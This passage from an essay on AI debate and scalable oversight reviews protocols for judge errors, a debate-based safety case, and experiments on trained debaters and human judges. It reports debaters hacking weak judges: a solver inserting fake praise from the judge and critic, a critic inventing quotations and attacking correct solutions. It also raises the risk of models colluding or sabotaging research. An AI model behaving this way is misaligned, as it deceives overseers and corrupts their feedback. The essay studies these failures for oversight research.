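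The effect on Bob's rule depends on which distribution sets the limit on how many of H's answers he may rewrite. Under the natural distribution, the old-style lists make up less than 0.1% of questions, so Bob may rewrite H's answers to all of them. He can then block Alice's false claims, but a dishonest Bob can also block every true claim that rests on such a list, so the debate can't settle any claim about these lists. Under the induced distribution, Bob may rewrite only one answer in a thousand, while H gets all thousand wrong. The assumption about H is then false, and the rule gives almost no protection.

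Developers can always observe the induced distribution by watching which questions trained debaters ask, but they may not know the natural distribution. Seeing the questions, however, doesn't tell developers how often H answers them correctly.

Dai raised his earlier worry about unfamiliar situations with Irving, since debaters may ask H questions that take long philosophical reflection to answer well. Irving hoped to find protocols that report uncertainty when the questions induced by debate are too far from natural ones. He conceded that these protocols won't be competitive with less careful methods if the questions people most need help with require moving that far. He also suggested using H's answers to familiar questions to check formal specifications, which could then be used for some of H's work.

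Dai doubted that this would help with philosophy, where formal theories that looked good at first have turned out to be flawed. Irving compared such theories to Newtonian physics, which is wrong at extreme speeds but still useful. Physicists saw signs of its limits long before they had a replacement. A debater might likewise argue that a question lies outside the range where a theory is known to work, and the system could then decline to answer. But Dai saw no way to define that range for a philosophical theory, and thought that using one beyond its range could be disastrous when there are adversaries.

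### A frozen copy of Bob

Bob can't write out the set of questions he wants to reject, because it has to cover every question anyone could put to H. Irving uses a saved copy of Bob instead. Once Bob has seen the question under debate, the developers take a snapshot of him, which Irving calls Cliff. They ask Cliff whether a question is in Bob's set, restoring him from the snapshot each time so that he doesn't remember earlier questions. They test him on questions drawn from μ to check that he rejects no more than a fraction ε. Alice and Bob then debate, knowing what Cliff is like, and Bob may set the answer to any question Cliff rejects.

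Without the resets, Cliff could accept everything during the test and then reject whatever Bob needed in the debate. The test needs a fairly large sample, because if Cliff rejects 0.1% of questions, there is a 5% chance that he rejects none of the first 3,000. A sample that large is practical because the questions go to a model rather than a person.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses the same ability to restore a model, in a protocol with no opponent. The verifier, the weaker party that checks an AI system's result, returns the system to a saved state before each question, so no answer can depend on the verifier's other questions. The guarantee fails if the system has outside storage that isn't also restored. Cliff would need to be cut off from such storage too, because a note left there during the test could tell him when the test was over.

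A harder problem is that Cliff has to work out in advance which questions H will get wrong. Irving considered building Cliff up gradually as the debate moves down the tree, but didn't see how to do it. The branches about construction and maintenance might both ask H about the same page of the contract, so the developers couldn't simply give each branch its own share of Bob's rejections.

### How large to make ε

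Dai asked how an experiment could establish ε when many of the questions people want to ask H have no known right answer. Irving replied that people can sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for example on a team with more expertise and time. Comparing H's answers with the team's would give some idea of ε if the developers know μ, which is hard. Otherwise, he would choose ε based on what is competitive instead of what is safe. Developers could pick a field such as AI safety research, raise ε until the debates stop making progress, and then lower it a little. He admitted this wasn't a great option.

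The procedure would find the largest ε at which debates remain useful, which may provide less protection than developers need. If H is wrong on 1% of questions but debates become useless once ε exceeds 0.1%, the procedure will settle near 0.1%, and developers won't be able to tell from the result that this is too low.

Dai's other objection was that the rule might make debate useless for the questions that matter. He imagined replacing H with an oracle for the halting problem, which correctly answers whether any given computer program will eventually stop, something no ordinary algorithm can do for every program. Alice and Bob are debating whether a program T stops, and μ makes all programs equally likely. Only a tiny fraction of programs bear on T, so Bob can change the oracle's answers about all of them. Unless Alice can prove her claim without the oracle, she is unlikely to win.

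The same could happen in the tram debate. The city's files might raise a few hundred questions, while μ might cover billions. An ε of 0.001 would then let Bob rewrite millions of answers, including all the independent answers Alice collects from the files. Limiting μ to questions about transport contracts would help Alice, but the developers would then need H's error rate to be below ε on those questions.

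Dai assumed that Bob chooses his set after seeing the question, as he does in the version with Cliff. If Bob had to choose beforehand, he couldn't aim at T. In principle an honest Bob would lose nothing, because the questions H gets wrong are the same whatever the debate is about. But Cliff, who already needs a lot of foresight in Irving's version, would then have to know H's mistakes on every subject.

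### The judge's errors in a safety case

Irving was trying to fill a gap in a safety case from the Institute. A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by producing false results. The developers train the agent through debate to be honest. To call it safe, they have to show that it plays the debate game well, that the game rewards correct answers, that the agent's error rate stays low in use, and that the setting can tolerate the errors that remain.

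The claim that the game rewards correct answers depends on the reliability of the human judge, H. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out over training, so they need to limit only systematic errors. They need two such limits because a model that simulates the human judge decides the debates. People's answers have to be close enough to the truth, and the model's answers have to be close enough to people's answers.

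Buhl and colleagues suggest trial debates on subjects with known answers, such as mathematics, though people might do worse on other subjects. On those, researchers can check whether the judgments look reasonable and avoid known biases, but they may miss biases nobody has identified. It is also unclear how low the systematic error has to be. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the most challenging parts of the safety case, so they exclude questions that involve value judgments to make it easier. One open problem they list is how to let debaters block questions on which people are probably biased, which Irving's rule for Bob attempts to solve.

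They assume that the agent makes its remaining errors exactly where the judge can't catch them, and that each does as much damage as possible. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions before the developers reset it, and 0.1% of them are bad. That gives about ten bad actions, which is acceptable if serious sabotage would take many more.

But the 0.1% is only as reliable as the limit on H's systematic errors for the questions debaters actually raise. If debates concentrate on a subject where H is always wrong, the true rate could be far higher. As an extra safeguard, before anyone uses a research paper the agent has written, another version of the model debates it several times, and the paper has to pass every time. This catches flaws H sometimes notices, but a flaw H reliably overlooks still passes every debate. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the overall argument is not strong with current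 techniques.

### What formal protocols assume about the judge

The mathematical work on debate has mostly dealt with problems other than judge error, such as the debaters' limited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) shows that two debaters with realistic limits can settle a computation using a constant amount of human judgment, however long the computation is. The result is correct relative to H's answers, even if those answers are wrong. With so few human answers in each debate, one mistake can decide the outcome. The model also assumes that the debaters can simulate H very accurately on any question. A debater who can do that and knows the right answers can work out where H goes wrong.

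*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses obfuscated arguments, in which one debater, Alice, splits a false claim into subclaims so that neither she nor her opponent, Bob, can find the false one. For example, Alice might claim that the product of two huge primes is itself prime. A quick primality test shows both debaters that she is wrong, but if she divides the possible factors into ranges and says that each range contains none, Bob can't tell which statement is false without factoring the number. Under the paper's rules, Bob gives a probability for each subclaim, and Alice has to pick a probability that she thinks is too high or too low. If she can't find the false subclaim either, she gains very little.

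For an honest Alice to be sure of winning, her argument must be stable, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a probability δ of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρδ, where ρ is a fixed number. For example, ρ is 4 when two thirds of the evidence supports a claim that needs only a majority. An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, which left an error in the main theorem that has since been fixed. If Alice has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects her claim, which makes it less useful but not less safe.

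Stability means tolerance of small changes in the probabilities of subclaims, not of mistakes by the judge. The last round compares Bob's probability with H's answer, which counts as the truth. Suppose the final claim is false, Bob gives it a probability of 5%, and Alice says this is too low. Alice loses 0.05 points in that round if H correctly rejects the claim, but gains 0.95 if H wrongly accepts it. The last round also carries the most weight, ρ times as much as the one before. Bob therefore does better if he learns to predict H's mistakes and gives a high probability to false claims that H believes. The debate then reaches the conclusion that the full tree would reach with those mistakes in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human error to future work.

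Irving's rule also needs Bob to be honest and capable, since someone has to know which of H's answers to rewrite. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) similarly object that debate assumes two equally able AI systems, one of which is truthful. They designed protocols in which a single AI system has to prove its result. These work if the computation is ε-robust, meaning that its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of H's answers change. A false output then requires more than that fraction of the answers to be false, so the verifier can spot-check the answers. If ε is 1% and the output is false, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding a false answer.

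Here ε is a share of the answers used in the computation, so nobody has to decide what counts as an ordinary question. Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement when the answers come from people, because people make mistakes. They suggest achieving it by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This should help with slips and mistakes that depend on the wording or on one person's habits, but not with mistakes that everyone shares. The spot-checks won't reveal shared mistakes either, because they compare the system's answers with H's.

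Guan and colleagues reduced the verifier's work further and tested their version with the digit classifier that judged the 2018 debate experiment. The verifier typically consulted the classifier about 76 times for computations that would consult it up to 67 million times. They counted the classifier's verdicts as correct even when it misread a digit, so the test measured the reduction in the verifier's work, not whether the method tolerates a fallible judge.

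*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) returns to two debaters and gives Bob a simpler task. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and answers each one. If Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in those answers, she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues from there, until H judges the last subclaim.

Suppose Alice says that most of the 99 published papers on a subject support some assumption. If she counts 50 papers in favour, a single mistake would overturn the majority, so she loses. If she counts 66 and there is no majority, she must be wrong about at least 17 of them, and Bob has about a one in four chance of drawing one of those. Over three such levels, he has at least a one in 64 chance of reaching a false leaf, so about 190 debates would catch a lie with 95% probability. Checking the full tree would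 take nearly a million judgments. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better on the same argument if it can access human judgment only by asking questions.

This protocol makes no explicit allowance for errors by H either. At the leaf, Alice wins if her answer matches H's. If H misjudges one of the 66 papers and Bob draws it, Alice loses for telling the truth. She can avoid this by giving the answer H would give, and with 65 papers out of 99 she still has a clear majority. Mistakes in her favour are more dangerous. If her false majority rests on 17 bad papers and H believes all of them, Bob will often draw a bad paper, and H will approve it each time.

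The limit on sensitivity still provides some protection. In the three-level example, a false claim requires false answers to at least one in 64 of the leaf questions, weighted by Bob's chance of drawing each. If H is wrong on a smaller share, Bob will sometimes reach a false answer that H recognises, and enough repetitions will expose Alice. Unlike a low error rate on ordinary questions, this margin applies to the questions the debate raises. But Alice writes those questions, so she can choose subclaims that H tends to misjudge until H's errors exceed one in 64. Bob's sensitivity test won't detect this because it only checks how the answers combine.

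## What trained debaters do to their judges

Irving warned that trained debaters might steer a judge towards the questions it gets wrong. In August 2026, a Google DeepMind team published an experiment that shows how this can happen and how far an opponent prevents it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a language model to win the approval of a weaker model, with and without a critic. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts supply the reward.)

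### A strong model with a weak judge

The model in training was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge stayed frozen, so it could not learn from its mistakes. The tasks were competition mathematics problems with known answers. Working alone, the judge solved about 67% of the problems held back for testing. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

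In the version without a critic, Alice solved a problem, and the judge read her solution and gave eight independent verdicts on whether the final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of verdicts in her favour. In the debate version, Bob wrote a critique before the judge decided, and his reward was the share of verdicts against Alice. The same model played Alice and Bob with different instructions, and could think privately before writing. In these two versions, the researchers used the true answers only to measure results. A third version rewarded Alice for matching the true answer, which shows roughly what training could achieve with a perfect judge.

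To detect hacking, the researchers had to measure how well the judge separated right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy alone can mislead, because if 75% of Alice's answers are right, a judge who approves everything is right 75% of the time. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) instead:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

Here TP and FN count the right answers the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN count the wrong answers it accepts and rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that guesses scores about 0.

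Suppose Alice gives 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones, and the judge accepts 70 of the right ones and 5 of the wrong ones, so the coefficient is 0.73. If Alice then learns to write more convincingly, the judge might accept 74 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. Her reward rises from 75% to 94%, but the coefficient falls to 0.34. Kenton and colleagues counted such a fall during training as hacking. The coefficient also falls if a critic persuades the judge to reject right answers.

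### With and without a critic

Without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising while the judge's coefficient steadily fell. Her accuracy improved at first, then declined. She had learned to add comments saying her solution was sound, written as if by the judge or by Bob, who wasn't taking part. About 90% of her solutions contained these comments by the time training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%.

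In one example, Alice had to count the orders in which a secretary might type the letters left in a pile. She wrongly assumed that the last letter had to be the first one typed after lunch, then added imaginary remarks in which Bob found no flaws and the judge praised her logic. The real judge repeated her reasoning and accepted the answer. As training went on, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge's parameters stayed fixed while Alice's solutions increasingly exploited its weaknesses.

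With a critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy levelled off instead of falling. She no longer impersonated the judge, though she still took shortcuts. Bob learned to point out skipped steps and unsupported claims. In one debate, Alice based a minimum on a value that the quantities in the problem could never reach. Bob explained this in a few sentences, and the judge worked through the algebra and rejected her answer.

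| Source of Alice's reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on true answers. This figure is uncertain because the top of that range comes from a single run. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge this is overconfident. The calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent, when they mostly succeed or fail together.

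The stability matters more than the two extra points because developers without the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and may keep training long after the judge has stopped being useful.

However, debate also trained Alice more slowly, because its learning rate was a quarter of the baseline's and only half of each batch taught her to solve problems. Slower learning could delay hacking even if the critic did nothing, and training a baseline equally slowly would show by how much. Slower learning seems less likely to explain the higher peak. In preliminary experiments, critics that did not learn alongside Alice gave results no better than the baseline, which suggests that Bob has to keep learning as she does.

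When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at mathematics did. They suggest that the judge may make much the same errors on every problem, whereas mathematical methods are more specific. If so, a flaw in the judge is dangerous because a trick that Alice finds on a few problems will work on many others.

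### The critic hacks the judge too

Bob's reward also depends on persuasion. In preliminary runs with no limit on the length of his critiques, the critiques grew much longer and Bob won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long text. In a post that shares the paper's title, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that Alice's accuracy collapsed in those runs. They attribute Bob's advantage to the order of play, since he reads Alice's solution before choosing his attack, whereas she has to prepare for any attack.

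The researchers therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised Bob for going over. Training went similarly at all three limits, although with 150 words Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably hack the judge unless the rules restrict them.

The limits did not make Bob honest. His instructions were usually to confirm correct solutions, but he earned more by attacking, and late in training he rarely conceded. He quibbled over the wording of problems, wrote in bold and capitals, and demanded that the judge reject "catastrophic" flaws. Brown-Cohen and Kenton can accept some of this because developers would keep only Alice's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare Bob to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible regardless of the truth. The method works as long as Alice is more likely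 to win when she is right. If Bob could defeat every solution, right or wrong, the reward would not teach her any mathematics.

The limits also have a drawback, because some errors take more than 150 words to explain. If Bob can't explain a subtle mistake clearly enough for the judge to understand, Alice is rewarded for it. The judge may also be slow to accept a good explanation. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded Bob for leading the judge to the correct verdict, which they determined from the true answers. Bob improved only slowly, although another test showed that the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too resistant to changing them.

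### How word limits differ from small inputs

A word limit and the low-bandwidth overseer both protect a judge by restricting what it reads, but only the low-bandwidth overseer makes the set of possible inputs small enough to check. At about one bit per character, there are roughly 10²⁴⁰ typical English texts of 150 words, and Christiano already felt unsafe with 10³⁰ possible queries. Nobody could check all the possible 150-word critiques for ones that fool the judge. The word limit worked because it removed one weakness that the researchers had seen Bob exploit, the judge's preference for long text.

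The judge also read Alice's whole solution, which had no word limit. It therefore had the context that meta-execution takes away from its workers, but was exposed to anything she wrote. The judge relied on the critic, rather than a restriction on input, for protection from her.

Kenton and colleagues tried something closer to dividing the judge's work. They had Alice write her solution as short numbered steps that the judge could check one at a time. Her accuracy peaked lower than in the ordinary version without a critic, then fell faster. They suspect that the format took capacity away from the mathematics. The same judge read every step, so this is only weak evidence about splitting a solution among separate workers.

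### A weaker judge and a misleading solver

The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. Bob now relied on bluffs, inventing quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claiming that she had misread the problem, and the judge often believed him. When Alice could reply, the judge did better, and her accuracy came close to her accuracy with the normal judge and no reply. Replying had given her no advantage with the normal judge, which needed less help.

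In another test, the researchers told Alice to give convincing wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and her accuracy rose to about its usual peak, probably because solving the problem was the easier way to win. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test, since a model that had learned to mislead might be harder to correct than one following a prompt.

Debate also needs both sides to want to win. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that already misaligned models could collude to fool the judge. Their method assumes that training starts before the models become misaligned and keeps rewarding each side for defeating the other.

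### Other trained and untrained critics

A concurrent experiment by Wells and others, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, had a less favourable result than DeepMind's. Wells's team also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with harsh, spurious objections, and the judge rejected a growing number of correct solutions. In longer debates, the critic sometimes approved a solution at first, then objected to it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

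The solver can improve even as the judge gets worse, because training depends on differences in reward. If right solutions win 20% of the verdicts and wrong ones win 5%, the judge rejects most right solutions, but the solver still earns more reward on average by being right. The critic may go on to erase this difference, which would remove the solver's incentive to be right.

Kenton and colleagues attribute part of the contrast to the tasks. Wells's model could already solve most of its problems before training, so the team weakened it by restricting how long it could think. DeepMind's model had more to learn, both as a solver and as a critic. The restrictions on Bob probably also matter, since without them he too exploited the judge.

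*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou) reports another case of misaligned incentives, from an experiment that trained language models to play prover-estimator debate with rewards designed to match the theory.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published in May 2026, measured how good a judge's verdicts would be as rewards, without doing any training. It used 976 programming problems, 120 visual logic puzzles, and five pairs of models in which the debaters were stronger than the judge. A model proposed an answer and argued for it, either alone or with a critic that could agree or disagree. The score was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the judge's performance on right and wrong answers.

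Adding the critic raised the score by 7 to 16 percentage points for three of the five pairs and made no measurable difference for the other two. In those three, most of the gain came from rejecting wrong answers. The judge accepted 7.3 to 10 percentage points fewer of them, and accepted right answers about as often as before. Accepting wrong answers is the kind of error Alice exploited in the DeepMind experiment.

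The pairs that improved met two conditions that the others did not: the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. This is a promising hypothesis, but five pairs are too few to establish a rule. In a later account that adds mathematics problems, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal say that debate helps when the judge is above a threshold of capability.

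In the May experiments, further argument after the critic's opening made no difference, but DeepMind's weakened judge did benefit from a reply. Training could explain the difference. Nobody had rewarded the May critics for winning, so they may have given the other side little to correct. DeepMind's Bob had learned to invent quotations, and a reply gave Alice a chance to expose them.

### People as judges

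An October 2026 study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people as well as models. Its 507 participants, spread over several conditions, chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, then chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. About half of the participants began with a mistaken belief about the wider topic.

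The table shows accuracy before and after a debate. The p-value is roughly the chance of seeing a change at least this large if the debate had no effect.

| Judge | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judging alone | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Groups of people, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
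| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

When a single AI system argued for one assigned answer instead, people's accuracy did not meaningfully change (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The debate therefore seems to have helped, but the evidence is weaker than the title suggests. The percentages for people judging alone fit a group of 92, with 38 right before the debate and 53 (57.6%) after it. The margin of error for a group of that size is about ten points either way, so their final accuracy was not clearly better than guessing. They also started below 50%, so they would tend to improve even if the debate merely confused them into guessing again.

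Participants who were very confident after a debate were more often right. Accepting only verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 raised accuracy to 75%, but only 28% of verdicts met that threshold. Participants' discussions after the debate did not improve their accuracy.

The AI judges gained less partly because they knew more to begin with. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were right about 85% of the time before reading anything, and both ended up much more accurate than the people. A better comparison would use questions on which people and models start out equally accurate. The study attempted this by instructing models to hold a mistaken belief about the topic. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. However, a model following an instruction to believe something may not change its mind the way a mistaken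 person does.

The results for panels of AI judges are relevant to amplification, which also relies on copies. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the only judge with the right answer abandoned it during discussion 25.8% of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer switched to the right one just 17.7% of the time. Panels of seven did no better overall than panels of three. But in panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Those judges were also assigned different personas, which may have contributed to the gain.

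These debaters argued for assigned statements and had never trained to win. The study therefore tests how people respond to an ordinary debate, not to debaters who have spent a long time learning what persuades them.

### People who already trust the answer

A judge often knows which answer the AI system favours and has good reason to trust the system. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects oversight. They told participants that a model was usually but not always right. In the main experiment, participants read the model's answers and researched them online, half of them with the model's guidance on what to look up. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

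This is a reason to doubt that H will be safe if given time to check. Someone who expects the tram price to include the vehicles may look for documents that confirm it and stop at the first one that seems to. The people who misjudged long passages in Wen and colleagues' experiment were short of time, but more time might not have helped them if they had spent it looking for confirmation.

An earlier version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), describes a second experiment, with 192 people. GPT-4 had answered 75% of the questions correctly. Half the participants read its arguments for both possible answers before discussing the question with it, and the rest went straight to the discussion. Reading both sides gave no overall advantage, but it improved accuracy on the questions the model had got wrong, where oversight matters most.

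Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which people working with a model had outperformed both people alone and the model alone. Participants may have done this by answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. This strategy helps less as the model improves, because there are fewer questions that people can answer correctly and the model can't. On factual questions, participants who kept talking to the model after its first reply were less likely to answer correctly.

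A judge who defers to the model can be highly accurate and still provide no useful training signal. If the model is right 99% of the time, a judge who always agrees with it will also be right 99% of the time, but will reward every mistake the model makes.

This deference is partly rational. If Alice is right 99% of the time and Bob objects to everything, his objection alone is no reason to doubt her. The judge has to examine what he says, and will usually find that he is wrong. After a hundred false alarms, many people would stop looking carefully. Bob's habit of attacking correct solutions may therefore do more harm with a human judge than it did with Flash Lite, which had no memory of earlier debates.

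Recchia and colleagues stress that their results apply only to the simple methods they tested and provide little evidence about the prospects of scalable oversight in general. Neither experiment included a trained critic, but seeing both sides helped when the model was wrong, which is some reason to add one.

### Whether an AI judge can stand in for a person

The DeepMind judge had weaknesses that few people share. A person would probably notice if a solution ended with made-up praise from the judge, and capitals might irritate them rather than persuade them. But people get tired, remember who was right last time and look for evidence that they were right. A protocol that protects Flash Lite from long critiques may do nothing about these human weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their judge and debaters had similar designs and training, and that a person judging a superhuman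 system might fail in different ways.

The same measurements would also be hard to make outside mathematics, because they depend on having the true answers. Even with those answers, the coefficient records only whether the verdict was correct, so a judge who rejects a wrong solution because of an imaginary error gets full credit. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides solutions in which experts have marked or described the real mistakes, and researchers could use them to test whether critics find those mistakes or win without finding them.

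Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect developers to use current models as judges that reward the next generation, because people can't read millions of tokens for every attempt at a task. People would design the rules of the debate and audit the results. If so, experiments with AI judges study the real system rather than a substitute for human judges, and the weaknesses that matter most during training would be those of AI judges.

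But human weaknesses would still matter in the audits, because the auditors would be reading answers from a model trained to convince a judge. Some of what it learned may also work on people, as happened with Wen and colleagues' evaluators. An experimenter could test this by having people judge the solutions and critiques that Alice and Bob produced late in training, using problems with known answers, and comparing the people's errors with Flash Lite's. The DeepMind experiment had no human judges and the October study had no trained debaters, so neither made that comparison.
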